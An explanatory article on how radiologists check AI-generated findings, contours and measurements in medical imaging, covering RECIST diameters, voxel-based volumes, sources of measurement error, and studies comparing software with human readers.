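# How clinicians verify AI-generated measurements and findings in medical imaging

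## What does imaging AI produce, and what does verifying it involve?

Imaging AI is software that analyses medical images, including X-rays, CT scans, MRI scans and ultrasound, and returns a result, such as a warning that a scan may show a bleed, an outline of a tumour, or a volume in millilitres. Most of these programs are neural networks, which developers train on large collections of images that people have already labelled. Most also come with the condition that a clinician checks the result before relying on it. That clinician is usually a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting images, but cardiologists, radiotherapists and radiographers do it too. This check is called verification, and it can be anything from a two-second glance to a full repeat of the work.

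### From scan to report

A CT scanner rotates an X-ray source around the patient and measures how much of the beam gets through at each angle. A computer uses those measurements to calculate how strongly each small block of tissue absorbs X-rays. Each block is called a voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel, and in a chest CT it might measure 0.7 mm by 0.7 mm across and 1 mm deep. One layer of voxels forms a cross-sectional image called a slice, and a chest scan with 1 mm slices has about 300 of them. MRI also produces slices made of voxels, but it uses a strong magnet and radio pulses to make hydrogen atoms in the body give off a signal. The operator can change the timing of the pulses to get several sets of images, called sequences, in which different tissues stand out.

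A CT voxel can take several thousand values, far more than the number of grey shades the eye can distinguish. The radiologist therefore picks a window, which is the range of values displayed from black to white. A lung window shows fine detail in the air-filled lung, while a soft-tissue window shows muscle and organs clearly but turns most of the lung black. Changing the window doesn't change the data, but it shifts where the edge of a structure appears to lie.

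To read a scan, the radiologist starts from the referring doctor's question, opens the new images beside any earlier ones and scrolls through the slices, often in more than one plane. If size matters, the radiologist measures it by placing electronic calipers on the image. The radiologist then writes a report that lists what is present or absent and ends with an impression, a short statement of what the findings mean overall. Many referring doctors act on the report without opening the images, so there are few chances to catch an error once the report is signed.

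### What the software returns

The simplest output is a flag on the whole scan. Some software, for example, looks for bleeding on head CT scans and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's queue. Prioritizing scans is among the everyday uses that radiology experts described to CNN in February 2026 (Eadicicco, *This job has become the ultimate case study*). A flag alone doesn't show where the suspected problem is, so the radiologist has to search the scan for whatever triggered it.

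A box or heat map also shows where the suspected abnormality is. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, September 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a program that detects and localises suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. A heat map colours the regions that most influenced the software's score. The colours fade gradually, so there is no definite edge to check.

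To contour a structure, the software assigns a set of voxels to it (the segmentation, or mask) and draws its border on each slice. Radiotherapy teams use contours to aim the beam at a tumour and keep it off nearby organs. *FDA Grants Clearance to GE HealthCare's AI-Enabled Auto-Contouring Software* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports on MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0, a GE HealthCare product that drafts these outlines.

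Imaging AI also produces numbers, such as the total volume of a brain tumour on MRI. A new tool from icometrix, a GE HealthCare company, computes this volume after segmenting the tumour. According to RTTNews' *GE HealthCare's Icometrix Seeks FDA Clearance For New AI Brain MRI Tools* (2026), the company has submitted the tool to the FDA, so it was not yet cleared at the time. When a number comes with the contour it was computed from, the clinician can inspect that contour. Some networks estimate a number directly from the image without drawing a contour, which leaves the clinician much less to inspect.

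The newest kind of output is the drafted report sentence, such as "No pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung) on a chest X-ray. Aidoc's First Read, which drafts such sentences, has an FDA breakthrough designation (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The designation gives a product priority in FDA review but does not permit its sale. In Eadicicco's February article, René Vidal, an engineering professor, thought that automatically filled reports were probably still far out. By June, DeepHealth (2026) was selling a product that puts findings and measurements from other AI tools into a report and drafts the impression. A radiologist at its parent company said that "a structured report is already waiting when I open a case". Sentences that report an absence, such as "No pneumothorax", are awkward to verify because they correspond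 to no mark on the image.

### How many devices there are

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled medical devices. As of its 4 September 2026 update, the list had 1,614 entries, covering decisions up to 29 June, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide to the agency's data by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Of these entries, 335 date from 2025, compared with 42 from the two decades up to 2015.

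That total covers all of medicine, and roughly three quarters of it is radiology. RT Medical, a software vendor, put the number of radiology devices at 1,164 of the 1,524 authorised by the end of March 2026. An exact figure for imaging is harder to give because the FDA categorises devices by review panel, which does not always match where doctors use them, as the software company GigHz pointed out in *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026). The FDA also warns that its lists are not comprehensive.

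Clinicians still need to check the output of an authorised device. According to IntuitionLabs, about 97% of the listed devices came through the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for evidence on every device cleared by early December 2025 and found three with studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Even excellent evidence about a product would not show that its output is right for a particular patient. Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, told Eadicicco that much of an algorithm's performance comes from the expert who reviews its output.

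### Five questions about one result

"Is the AI right?" is really several questions, and a result can do well on some and badly on others:

1. Has the software marked the right structure?
2. Is the edge in the right place?
3. Is anything missing?
4. Does the number follow from the marking?
5. Does the result suit the clinical decision?

A lung nodule is a small, roughly round spot in the lung. It is usually harmless but occasionally an early cancer, and growth between scans is one of the main warning signs. In an invented but ordinary case, a radiologist measured a nodule in a patient's right upper lung at 6 mm last year. This year, the AI software outlines the nodule and reports a longest diameter of 9 mm.

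The AI correctly identified the structure as a nodule. A blood vessel that crosses a slice can look exactly like a nodule on that slice, but a vessel continues as a tube when the radiologist scrolls up and down, and this structure ends.

The contour wrongly includes a short stretch of vessel that touches the nodule. The nodule itself still measures 6 mm. This mistake is easy to see once someone looks for it, but the position of an edge is partly a matter of convention. *ESR Essentials*, a practice guide for radiologists (Chupetlovska, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025), shows a single lung lesion that measures 4.7 cm³ when outlined on a soft-tissue window and 10.8 cm³ when outlined on a lung window. Neither volume comes from a drawing error, so a checker has to know which window applies before calling either outline wrong.

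The software has also missed a second nodule, in the left lower lung. Checking the contour on the right, however carefully, will not reveal it, so the radiologist has to search the rest of both lungs as though the software had never run.

The longest line across the contour is 9 mm, so someone who checked only the arithmetic would not notice that the outline is wrong. The step from outline to number can also fail by itself, for example if the software uses the wrong voxel spacing or the report template attaches the figure to a different nodule.

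The clinical decision depends on whether the nodule has grown. Comparing 9 mm with last year's 6 mm suggests that it has grown by half, so the patient may have further scans or a biopsy for a nodule that has not changed. In this case, the error began with the contour the software drew around the nodule. But even if the contour and volume were correct, clinicians could not use the new volume to assess growth if last year's record held only a diameter. Someone would first have to measure both scans the same way.

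### Looking, measuring again, auditing

Clinicians can put very different amounts of effort into answering these questions. In a visual plausibility check, the radiologist judges whether the output looks reasonable. A contour that sits on the nodule and broadly matches its shape will often pass, even if it also includes a vessel. The check takes seconds and is good at catching gross failures, such as a contour on a rib.

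An independent re-measurement is made without using the AI's number or contour. For example, the radiologist hides the overlay (whatever the software drew on the image), places calipers on the nodule and measures 6 mm. Dragging one end of the software's line to a better spot is a useful correction, but it isn't independent because it starts from the software's measurement. Two measurements rarely match exactly, so a department needs to know roughly how large a difference should cause concern.

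Measuring a diameter by hand takes little time, but measuring a volume can take much longer. According to Chupetlovska and colleagues, a radiologist can take from a few minutes to 150 minutes to segment one lesion entirely by hand. A busy department is unlikely to do that for every scan, so the realistic way to check a volume is to look at the contour and adjust it.

An audit takes place weeks or months later, when another person reconstructs how the department reached a result and checks whether it was correct. This is possible only if someone kept the contour, the software version, the images it ran on and any edits. Chupetlovska and colleagues recommend storing segmentations in a standard file format and tracking both the accuracy of the contours and the time radiologists spend adjusting them. An audit usually comes too late to change the first decision about a patient, but it can reveal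 a pattern that no radiologist would notice from one scan, such as a program that regularly includes neighbouring vessels in its contours.

### The terms for accuracy and error

Showing that an output is wrong requires a reference standard, which is the answer researchers use to score a reader or a program. For the nodule, this could be a biopsy or a long enough run of later scans without growth. For a contour, the best available standard is often an outline agreed on by several experts, though experts differ more on small or irregular lesions than on large, well-defined organs.

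Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports both for the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. With AI support, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.55 per 1,000 were found between screening rounds. Screening therefore caught 6.4 of 7.95, a sensitivity of 80.5%, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, which means about 15 false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women, more than twice the number of cancers found. The results with AI support are for radiologists working with the software, and the software alone might do better or worse.

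The Dice coefficient scores how well two segmentations overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. It is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of both volumes:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Suppose the radiologist's mask of the nodule has 230 voxels, and the software's has those 230 plus 20 voxels of vessel. The Dice score is 2 × 230 / (230 + 250), or 0.96, which most people would call excellent. But the extra voxels form a thin spur that increases the longest diameter from 6 mm to 9 mm, while adding less than a tenth to the volume. A high Dice score shows that the masks overlap well, but it is rather weak evidence that any particular measurement from the software's mask is accurate.

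Clinicians checking AI output can show automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over their own evidence or judgement. For example, a radiologist who would have measured a nodule at 6 mm unaided might accept the AI's measurement of 9 mm. Accepting a wrong suggestion in this way is a commission error. An omission error is missing something because the AI did not mark it, as when the radiologist checks the marked nodule but misses the unmarked one in the left lung. Sánchez's review includes experiments in which readers became much less accurate when the AI was wrong or had missed a cancer, though the evidence comes from small or non-randomised studies. Remeasuring a diameter with the AI overlay hidden can expose a commission error, but finding an omission error requires searching the parts of the scan that the software left unmarked.

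## How is a two-dimensional measurement made and checked?

A radiologist measures a diameter by drawing a straight line across a structure on one slice. Software either places the two ends of the line directly or outlines the structure and finds the longest line across the outline. In both cases the measurement is fairly easy to check because it consists of two points on one image.

### Drawing the line

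The radiologist first decides which lesion to measure. This is easy if the patient has one lung nodule, but a patient whose cancer has spread to the liver may have twenty lesions, and radiologists don't measure them all. The radiologist then chooses a plane. Most CT measurements use axial slices, which cut across the body at right angles to the spine. The computer can also produce lengthwise slices from the same voxels, and a lesion that looks round in one plane may be long in another. Finally, the radiologist scrolls to the slice where the lesion looks largest and places two caliper points on the lesion's opposite edges.

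The software calculates the length from the pixel size, using Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose the two points are 24 columns and 10 rows apart, and each pixel is 0.7 mm square. The distances are 24 × 0.7 = 16.8 mm across and 10 × 0.7 = 7.0 mm down, so the length is √(16.8² + 7.0²), or 18.2 mm. If the radiologist had placed each point 0.7 mm further out, the line would be 1.4 mm longer. That is 8% of this lesion's length, but it would be 14% for a 10 mm lesion, so small lesions are harder to measure consistently in percentage terms.

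If the department saves the slice and the line's two endpoints along with the number, a second person can repeat the check in seconds. They open the slice and see whether the line runs from edge to edge, whether a longer one would fit, and whether the number belongs to the right lesion. To re-measure independently, they hide the line and draw their own. If the report gives only "18 mm", they have to guess where the first reader measured.

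However, a well-placed line can still be on the wrong slice. Suppose the 18.2 mm line is on slice 112, but the lesion is 22 mm across on slice 116. Nothing on slice 112 looks wrong, so the checker will find the longer diameter only by scrolling. The checker also has to go back through the scan to tell whether the first reader should have measured a different lesion, because the saved line doesn't show that.

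### From diameters to a response category

Cancer trials have to judge from a set of diameters whether a treatment is working. The usual method is RECIST 1.1, which *New response evaluation criteria in solid tumours* (Eisenhauer, Therasse and colleagues, 2009) set out for trials in adults and children. It is still the standard that radiologists learn. For example, the programme for Cancer Core Europe's *RECIST* workshop in November 2026 begins with its basic principles.

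Before treatment starts, the reader chooses up to five target lesions, with no more than two in any organ. Both lungs count as one organ, according to *The guidelines*, a page of clarifications from EORTC, the European cancer research organisation that hosts the criteria. On CT with slices no thicker than 5 mm, a target lesion must be at least 10 mm across. The reader records its longest diameter in the plane of measurement. Lymph nodes have a different rule because healthy people have them too. For a node, the reader records the short axis, which is the width at right angles to the longest diameter. A node qualifies as a target only if its short axis is at least 15 mm.

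Anyone checking AI measurements needs to know that a lymph node must be wide enough to count as a target lesion, whatever its length. A node that is only 12 mm wide should not be a target lesion, even if the software has correctly measured its length as 20 mm.

The reader adds up the diameters to get a baseline sum, then measures the same lesions on each later scan. *Semantic representation of reported measurements in radiology* lists the cut-offs for response and progression, and a patient who meets none of them has stable disease:

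- **Complete response:** all target lesions have disappeared, and any diseased lymph nodes have shrunk to less than 10 mm in the short axis.
- **Partial response:** the sum has fallen by at least 30% from baseline.
- **Progressive disease:** the sum has risen by at least 20%, and by at least 5 mm, from its smallest value so far. A new lesion also counts as progression.

Response is measured from the baseline sum, but progression is measured from the smallest sum recorded, and the two are easy to confuse. In an example from EORTC, the sum falls from 165 mm at baseline to 63 mm by week 8, a 62% decrease that counts as a partial response. Eight weeks later it is 65 mm, only 2 mm above the smallest sum, so the response continues. If the sum later reached 76 mm, it would be 20.6% above the smallest sum and count as progression, even though it would still be less than half the baseline sum.

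Eisenhauer and colleagues added the 5 mm requirement to stop readers calling progression too readily when the sum is very small. A rise from 15 mm to 18 mm is 20%, but 3 mm is not much more than the difference a reader might get by measuring the same lesions twice. The requirement matters whenever the smallest sum is below 25 mm, because a 20% rise is then less than 5 mm.

A difference of one millimetre can change the response category. If the baseline sum of lesion diameters is 50 mm, a follow-up sum of 35 mm is a partial response and one of 36 mm is stable disease. Leszczyńska, Seweryn and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Artificial Intelligence for RECIST-Based Radiologic Treatment Response Assessment in Solid Tumors* that software could flag these borderline changes for closer review by a radiologist.

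The 2009 guideline rules out ultrasound for measuring lesions, partly because nobody can reproduce the whole examination afterwards for an independent reviewer. Its working group considered replacing diameters with volumes, but thought volume measurement was not yet standardised or widely available enough.

RECIST was not designed to guide everyday treatment, and the guideline leaves such use to the treating oncologist's judgement. But oncologists increasingly rely on it in daily care, according to *A European Society of Oncologic Imaging (ESOI) survey on the radiological assessment* of treatment response. The disagreements between readers therefore also matter outside trials.

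### Why two readers disagree

The broadest evidence on these disagreements comes from *Assessing the reliability of Response Evaluation Criteria In Solid Tumors (RECIST)* (Smesseim, Bucho and colleagues, 2026), a review of 88 studies, half of which had 50 patients or fewer. It found consistent support for three causes: which lesions readers choose, how they measure them, and the type and quality of the images.

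The choice of lesions can make a large difference. In one study from the review, Zhao and colleagues (2014) asked three radiologists to choose target lesions in patients with colorectal cancer that had spread. Of the 198 lesions they chose between them, 33% were chosen by all three radiologists, 28% by two, and 39% by only one. Even if the radiologists had placed every line perfectly, they would have been adding up measurements from different sets of lesions.

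Keil and colleagues (2014) studied how the choice of lesions affects the final response category in 41 patients with metastatic breast cancer. When two readers chose the same lesions, they agreed on the response in 19 of 25 patients (76%). When they chose different ones, they agreed in 3 of 16 (19%). But the groups are small, and the patients whose readers chose differently may have had more complicated disease.

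Beaumont and colleagues (2018) compared hospital readers with independent reviewers in 179 patients with lung cancer. The two disagreed about response more often when they had chosen the same target lesions than when they had chosen different ones. Most of the disagreements were about whether a new lesion had appeared. More careful measurement would not settle that question, and a reviewer who checks only the saved measurement lines would miss a new lesion.

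*A call for objectivity*, a wish list from radiologists for RECIST 1.1, proposes a return to ten target lesions in the hope that readers' choices would overlap more. I expect that would help where readers now pick five lesions out of twenty, but it would also give them more lines to draw and check. In a simulation that Smesseim and colleagues describe, five lesions gave almost the same response assessments as ten, while fewer than five led to substantial disagreement.

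Readers also disagree about the length of the same lesion. Muenzel and colleagues (2012) found that measurements varied by an average of 5.9% when the same reader repeated them and 7.1% between readers. This variation is only partly random, and the systematic part does not average out over more patients. In a kidney-cancer trial, hospital readers reported tumour changes that were 7.5% more favourable than those reported by central reviewers, who also found progression more often (22.5% of patients against 18.6%).

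Repeating the scan can also change the measurement. Oxnard and colleagues (2011) scanned 30 people with lung cancer twice within 15 minutes, too short a time for a tumour to grow. Most diameters (84%) changed by no more than 10%, but the changes ranged from a 23% shrinkage to a 31% growth. A few measurements would therefore have counted as progression. It is unclear how many, because the review gives the figure as three patients (10% of the 30) in one place and 3% in another.

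Software can reduce the disagreement over length. With a semi-automatic tool, the reader typically marks a lesion, the software finds its edge, and the reader corrects the result. Of the 19 studies that compared such tools with manual measurement, 18 found less disagreement with the software. In Folio and colleagues' study (2013), for example, the average variation fell from 26.4% to 8.9%. But two readers who start from the same software contour tend to agree even when the contour is wrong, so these studies show that the measurements are more consistent but mostly can't show that they are more accurate.

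The exception was van Kessel and colleagues' study (2012) of liver metastases, where readers differed by 4.2% on manual diameters and 14.9% on automatic volumes. A small percentage error in diameter becomes roughly three times as large in volume, so the two methods were about equally consistent. The automatic volumes also did not improve agreement on the response category, so this study gives no reason to prefer them.

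There is much less evidence on AI that carries out the whole RECIST assessment. Leszczyńska and colleagues found only four studies in which AI assigned the response category and researchers tested the result against a reference standard. Two of these used radiology reports rather than images. In one of the two image studies, with 58 melanoma patients, people selected the lesions and the software outlined and measured them, so the study did not test the software's choice of lesion, on which readers often differ. In the other image study, the software also found the lesions, but only in the liver and at a single centre.

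It is uncertain how much this disagreement harms patients. Smesseim and colleagues cite work by Mandrekar and colleagues in which changing the RECIST cut-offs made little difference to predictions of survival. That is reassuring about trial results, which average over many people, but less so for one patient whose doctor stops a drug because of a 21% rise. The review also did not include a formal assessment of the quality of its 88 studies, which measured agreement in too many different ways for their results to be combined.

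### When one line misses the shape

A diameter describes a sphere completely, but tumours are often irregular. In a study by Villemaire and colleagues (2011), readers measured phantoms, which are artificial objects of known size. Diameters, areas and volumes were all accurate for spheres, but only volumes matched the true size well for irregular objects.

*The value of AI for assessing longitudinal brain metastases treatment response* (Andrearczyk, Schiappacasse and colleagues, 2025) compared diameters and volumes for 448 lesions on 184 MRI scans from 49 patients whose melanoma had spread to the brain. The lesions were contoured twice, by a radiologist working by hand and by a neural network. A computer then calculated the longest axial diameter and the volume from each contour. Separately, two radiologists measured diameters directly on the images.

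Diameters measured by hand averaged 8.01 mm, while those derived from contours averaged 10.64 mm for the radiologist's contours and 10.63 mm for the AI's. The large difference was therefore between drawing a line directly and deriving it from a contour, whether a person or the AI drew the contour. A computer finds the longest possible line across a contour, including any small spur, while a person may draw a shorter one. However, different radiologists drew the lines and the contours, so some of the difference could come from where each saw the edge.

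A department shouldn't switch measurement methods during a patient's treatment. A lesion that measured 8.0 mm by hand and then 10.6 mm from a contour would appear to have grown by about a third without having changed. For a single lesion, the study counted a 20% increase in diameter as progression and did not also require an increase of at least 5 mm, which would have prevented this mistake.

The researchers also tested how the angle of a patient's head in the scanner affects the measurement. For example, if a cigar-shaped lesion 20 mm long and 10 mm wide lies flat within an axial slice, its longest diameter on that slice is 20 mm. If the head tilts by 20° so that one end of the lesion rises, no single slice contains the lesion's full length, and the longest line on any slice is about 17 mm. The measured diameter falls by 14% even though the lesion's volume hasn't changed.

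To measure this effect, Andrearczyk and colleagues rotated each contour by computer from −20° to 20° in steps of 2° and measured its size at all 21 angles. They used the cube root of each volume to compare its variation fairly with that of a diameter. Volumes varied significantly less than diameters, and sizes from AI contours varied less than those from hand-drawn ones. The small remaining changes in volume came from recalculating the voxels after each rotation.

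This is good evidence that diameters depend on the angle of the slice, but it is limited evidence about accuracy. The researchers expected similar results for hand-measured diameters, but that remains untested because the radiologists would have had to measure every lesion again at every angle. The researchers also did not know the true size of any lesion, and they point out that a method that always gave the same random number would be perfectly stable.

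### Estimating a volume from three diameters

Clinicians can get a rough volume without contouring anything by measuring length, width and depth and treating the structure as an ellipsoid, a stretched or flattened sphere:

V = π/6 × a × b × c

A kidney that measures 18 cm by 9 cm by 8 cm has an estimated volume of 0.524 × 18 × 9 × 8, or about 679 mL. If the reader makes each diameter 10% too long, the estimate rises by 33% (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331), to about 904 mL. If each diameter is 10% too short, the estimate is 27% too low. An error of 10% in just one diameter changes the volume by only 10%, and random errors in the three diameters can partly cancel out. Consistent errors, such as always placing the points slightly outside the edge, therefore distort the volume most.

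A second person can quickly check the three lines, but even accurate lines don't show that the organ is shaped like an ellipsoid. This is a particular concern in polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition in which cysts gradually enlarge the kidneys and make them lumpy. Doctors use total kidney volume, adjusted for height and age, to sort patients into classes 1A to 1E. Patients in class 1C or above may get worse quickly, so their doctors consider tolvaptan, a drug that slows cyst growth.

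*Comparison Between the Human-Sourced Ellipsoid Method and Kidney Volumetry Using Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on 32 patients. A nephrology professor and a trained clinician each estimated kidney volume with the ellipsoid formula, while AI software contoured the kidneys on CT and calculated their volume. The AI volumes were on average 260.7 mL larger than the clinician's and 159.5 mL larger than the professor's.

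The difference from the professor was not statistically significant, and the paper describes the two results as comparable. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −12 mL to 331 mL, so a sizeable difference is still quite possible. The averages are also hard to reconcile. If they all come from the same patients, the professor's volumes should be about 101 mL larger than the clinician's (260.7 − 159.5), but the reported difference is only 25.4 mL.

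The paper also reports intraclass correlations of 0.991 and 0.983 between the AI and the two human readers, where 1 is perfect agreement. These values are less impressive than they look because the kidney volumes ranged from 432 mL to 6,984 mL. Over such a wide range, almost any sensible method will rank large kidneys above small ones, and the correlation can stay very high even when one method gives volumes a couple of hundred millilitres larger than another.

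For treatment, the class matters more than the exact volume. The professor put 18 of the 32 patients in class 1C or above, and the AI and the clinician each put 19 there. The paper gives only totals, which could be this close even if some patients moved up across the treatment threshold while others moved down. The differences are easier to see within the higher classes, where the AI put 16 patients in 1C and one in 1D, while the professor put 12 in 1C and five in 1D.

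Yang and colleagues conclude that the AI was more accurate than the trained clinician. I don't think their data can support this, because nobody knew the true volume of any kidney. The AI may have included tissue outside the kidney, the clinician may have drawn the lines too short, or the ellipsoid may have been a poor fit. At least one author is affiliated with the software's maker, which is another reason to want an independent test. To find out which volume was closest to the true one, Yang and colleagues would have had to trace both kidneys by hand on every slice, which they acknowledge they did not do.

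## How is a three-dimensional volume made and checked?

Tracing a kidney on every slice, which Yang and colleagues did not do, gives a volume without assuming that the kidney is an ellipsoid. The traced regions form a mask, and a computer multiplies the number of voxels in the mask by the volume of one voxel. Anyone can repeat the multiplication, so almost all the uncertainty in the volume comes from the mask.

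### Counting voxels

Suppose a round lung nodule is 10 mm across and each voxel measures 0.7 mm by 0.7 mm by 1 mm, giving it a volume of 0.49 mm³. A perfect mask would contain about 1,069 voxels, for a total volume of 1,069 × 0.49 = 524 mm³, or roughly half a millilitre.

The voxel's depth is the only figure in this sum that is easy to get wrong. It must be the distance from one slice to the next, which can be less than the slice thickness because slices can overlap. If slices 2.5 mm thick are 1.25 mm apart, a program that uses the thickness will double every volume, even when the contour looks correct on every slice.

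*Development of a lung nodule volumetry tool for quality assurance assessment* (Siddiki, Gallego Manzano and colleagues, 2026) describes one fairly simple way to make the mask. The user clicks on a voxel inside the nodule, and the program adds connected voxels brighter than a threshold, then fills any holes. CT brightness is measured in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. For solid nodules the threshold is −400 HU, roughly halfway between soft tissue and air-filled lung. Neural networks produce the same kind of mask.

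At the edge of the nodule, many voxels contain both nodule and lung, and the scanner records one average value for each. Radiologists call this the partial volume effect. If the nodule is at +100 HU and the lung at −900 HU, a voxel that is half nodule will be at −400 HU. An ordinary mask has to count the whole voxel or none of it. Siddiki and colleagues' program counts part of it instead. For solid nodules, the fraction is

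(voxel − lung) / (nodule − lung)

so a voxel at −650 HU counts as a quarter of a voxel.

These mixed voxels matter most in small structures. In a 5 mm nodule, 63% of the volume lies within 0.7 mm of the surface, compared with 36% in a 10 mm nodule and 13% in a 30 mm tumour. Guedes Pinto, Penha and colleagues reviewed 137 studies in *Factors influencing the outcome of volumetry tools for pulmonary nodule analysis* (2023). They concluded that much of the variation in nodule volumes comes from the ratio of surface to inner voxels and from the contrast between the nodule and the surrounding lung. They report that volumes are too unreliable for judging growth in nodules under 5 mm.

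### What a small shift of the edge does

The volume of a sphere with radius r is 4/3 × π × r³. If the contour lies a distance δ too far out all the way round, the measured volume divided by the true volume is

(r + δ)³ / r³ = 1 + 3δ/r + 3(δ/r)² + (δ/r)³

When δ is much smaller than r, the last two terms are tiny, and the relative error is about 3δ/r.

If the contour of a 10 mm nodule is 0.5 mm too far out all the way round, the nodule measures 11 mm, which is 10% too wide. Tripling that percentage gives an estimated volume error of 30%, and the formula for a sphere gives 33%. For a 30 mm tumour, the same shift adds only 10% to the volume. Half a millimetre is less than the width of one voxel in this example, so a radiologist looking at the contour would have little chance of noticing the error.

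The extra volume is roughly the surface area multiplied by the shift, so the percentage error is largest for shapes with a lot of surface for their volume. If the contour is 0.5 mm too far out on both faces of a sheet of tumour 5 mm thick, the sheet is measured as 6 mm thick, which adds 20% to its volume however wide it is. A sheet of this thickness about 5.3 cm square has the same volume as the 30 mm tumour, but twice the error.

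Real growth, like measurement error, changes a nodule's volume by a larger percentage than its diameter, so volumes are not three times less reliable than diameters. A nodule that grows from 10 mm to 11 mm gains 33% in volume. A change in volume suggests growth only if it is larger than the measurement error. For lung nodules, the usual limit is 25%, according to Guedes Pinto and colleagues, and a smaller change could easily be measurement error. A 25% increase makes a 10 mm nodule only 0.8 mm wider, which would be hard to establish with calipers. But a nodule that has not grown would show the same increase if its contour were placed 0.4 mm further out on the second scan. For a 6 mm nodule, a shift of 0.23 mm is enough.

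### When an error cancels between two scans

Some errors cancel out when a radiologist compares two scans. If the software makes every volume 10% too large, a nodule that grows from 500 mm³ to 750 mm³ will measure 550 mm³ and 825 mm³, which is still 50% growth.

A contour that is always 0.5 mm too far out adds proportionally more to a small nodule than to a large one. The error still cancels between scans if the nodule is stable. But if the nodule grows from 10 mm to 12 mm in diameter, its true volume rises by 73%, while the contours are 11 mm and 13 mm across and show a rise of only 65%.

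The error does not cancel if the contour is shifted on only one scan. If a stable 10 mm nodule was contoured accurately last year and 0.5 mm too far out this year, its volume will appear to have grown by a third. The error also remains when a decision depends on a single volume, such as when doctors use kidney volume to decide whether to consider tolvaptan.

The 73% in this example is also the RECIST cut-off for progression, converted from diameter to volume. A sphere whose diameter rises by 20% has 1.2³ = 1.728 times its former volume. The nodule's true volume has therefore reached the cut-off, but its measured volume has not. For a partial response, the diameter must fall by 30%, which leaves 0.7³ = 0.343 of the volume, a fall of 66%.

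These conversions work only for a single lesion that keeps its shape. If a sheet of tumour thickens from 5 mm to 6 mm, its volume rises by 20% but its longest diameter may not change. The conversions also fail when measurements of several lesions are added together. Suppose a patient has two round tumours, 40 mm and 10 mm across, and the small one grows to 20 mm. The sum of diameters rises from 50 mm to 60 mm, a 20% increase, which counts as progression. The total volume rises by only 11%, because the large tumour makes up nearly all of it. A department that switches to volumes therefore needs cut-offs tested on volumes.

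### Why the edge moves

The edge can shift between scans even if the patient's disease has not changed, and one reason is slice thickness. Chupetlovska and colleagues show a liver tumour that measured 175 cm³ on 5 mm slices and 167 cm³ on 1 mm slices. For a much smaller tumour, the volumes were 0.97 cm³ and 0.85 cm³, a difference of 12%.

Thicker slices gave larger volumes in both of those examples, but not in *Are quantitative features of lung nodules reproducible at different CT acquisition and reconstruction parameters?*, which compared eight slice thicknesses on the same 23 cases. Volumes there averaged 2.2% above each case's mean at 1.5 mm and 4.2% below it at 5 mm. The results also varied more from case to case when slices were thicker than 2 mm. A department therefore can't apply a standard correction for slice thickness. Guedes Pinto and colleagues advise using slices thin enough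 for a nodule to appear on at least three in a row, and they consider slices of 2.5 mm or more too thick to detect 1 mm of growth in diameter.

The measured volume also depends on the reconstruction kernel, a filter that the computer applies when it turns the scanner's measurements into images. A lung kernel sharpens edges but makes the image grainier, while a standard kernel gives a smoother image. Siddiki and colleagues scanned artificial nodules of known size in a model chest and reconstructed the images with 13 combinations of settings. With slices 2.5 mm thick and 0.625 mm apart, solid nodules measured 7.1% too small on average with the standard kernel and 5.9% too large with the lung kernel. Switching from the standard kernel to the lung kernel between two scans, with no other change, would therefore make a stable nodule appear to grow by about 14%.

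No combination of settings was best for every nodule. A lung kernel with a narrow field of view, which makes the pixels smaller, gave the most accurate volumes for solid nodules, but the same settings overestimated the volume of the faintest hazy nodules by 110% on average. Siddiki and colleagues suggest that the extra graininess obscured the nodules' weak edges. Measurements of the hazy 3 mm nodules were so unreliable at every setting that the researchers left them out of the statistics. The reported errors for the other nodules may be somewhat too low, because the researchers chose the brightness thresholds using the same scans on which they tested the program.

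Injected contrast dye can have a larger effect than either of these. Chupetlovska and colleagues show a liver tumour that measured 6.7 cm³ while the dye was mainly in the arteries and 3.0 cm³ once it had reached the liver's veins. The patient's breathing matters too. Guedes Pinto and colleagues describe a study by Goo and colleagues in which nodules measured 23% larger after breathing out than after breathing in, although other studies found effects too small to matter clinically.

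Finally, the software may change. Nearly all the comparisons in Guedes Pinto and colleagues' review found significant differences between programs, and one found differences between versions of the same program. In a test of six programs on repeat scans, about 95% of the differences between scans fell within ±13% for the most consistent program and within ±21% for the least consistent. The reviewers advise keeping the same program and version throughout a patient's follow-up, though they accept that hospitals upgrade software and patients move. If the old images are still available, the department can instead run the new version on both scans.

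It is less clear how often this variation leads to a wrong decision, because only 16 of the 137 studies provided the data needed to judge whether it was large enough for a radiologist to mistake it for growth.

### Four programs and four readers

*Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared four commercial lung-nodule programs with four radiologists. The researchers placed 169 artificial nodules in a model chest in 60 arrangements. They scanned each arrangement at three radiation doses and reconstructed each scan in six ways, which gave 1,080 sets of images. The radiologists read the scans twice, once as ordinary CT slices and once with volume rendering, a display that uses colour and transparency to show depth.

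| Program or method | Nodules detected | Average volume error |
|---|---|---|
| InferRead CT Lung | 93% | 33.1% |
| Siemens Lung CAD | 68% | 13.9% |
| uAI-ChestCare | 92% | 9.7% |
| LungDoc | 95% | 29.4% |
| Radiologists, CT slices | 72% | 15.0% |
| Radiologists, volume rendering | 92% | 14.6% |

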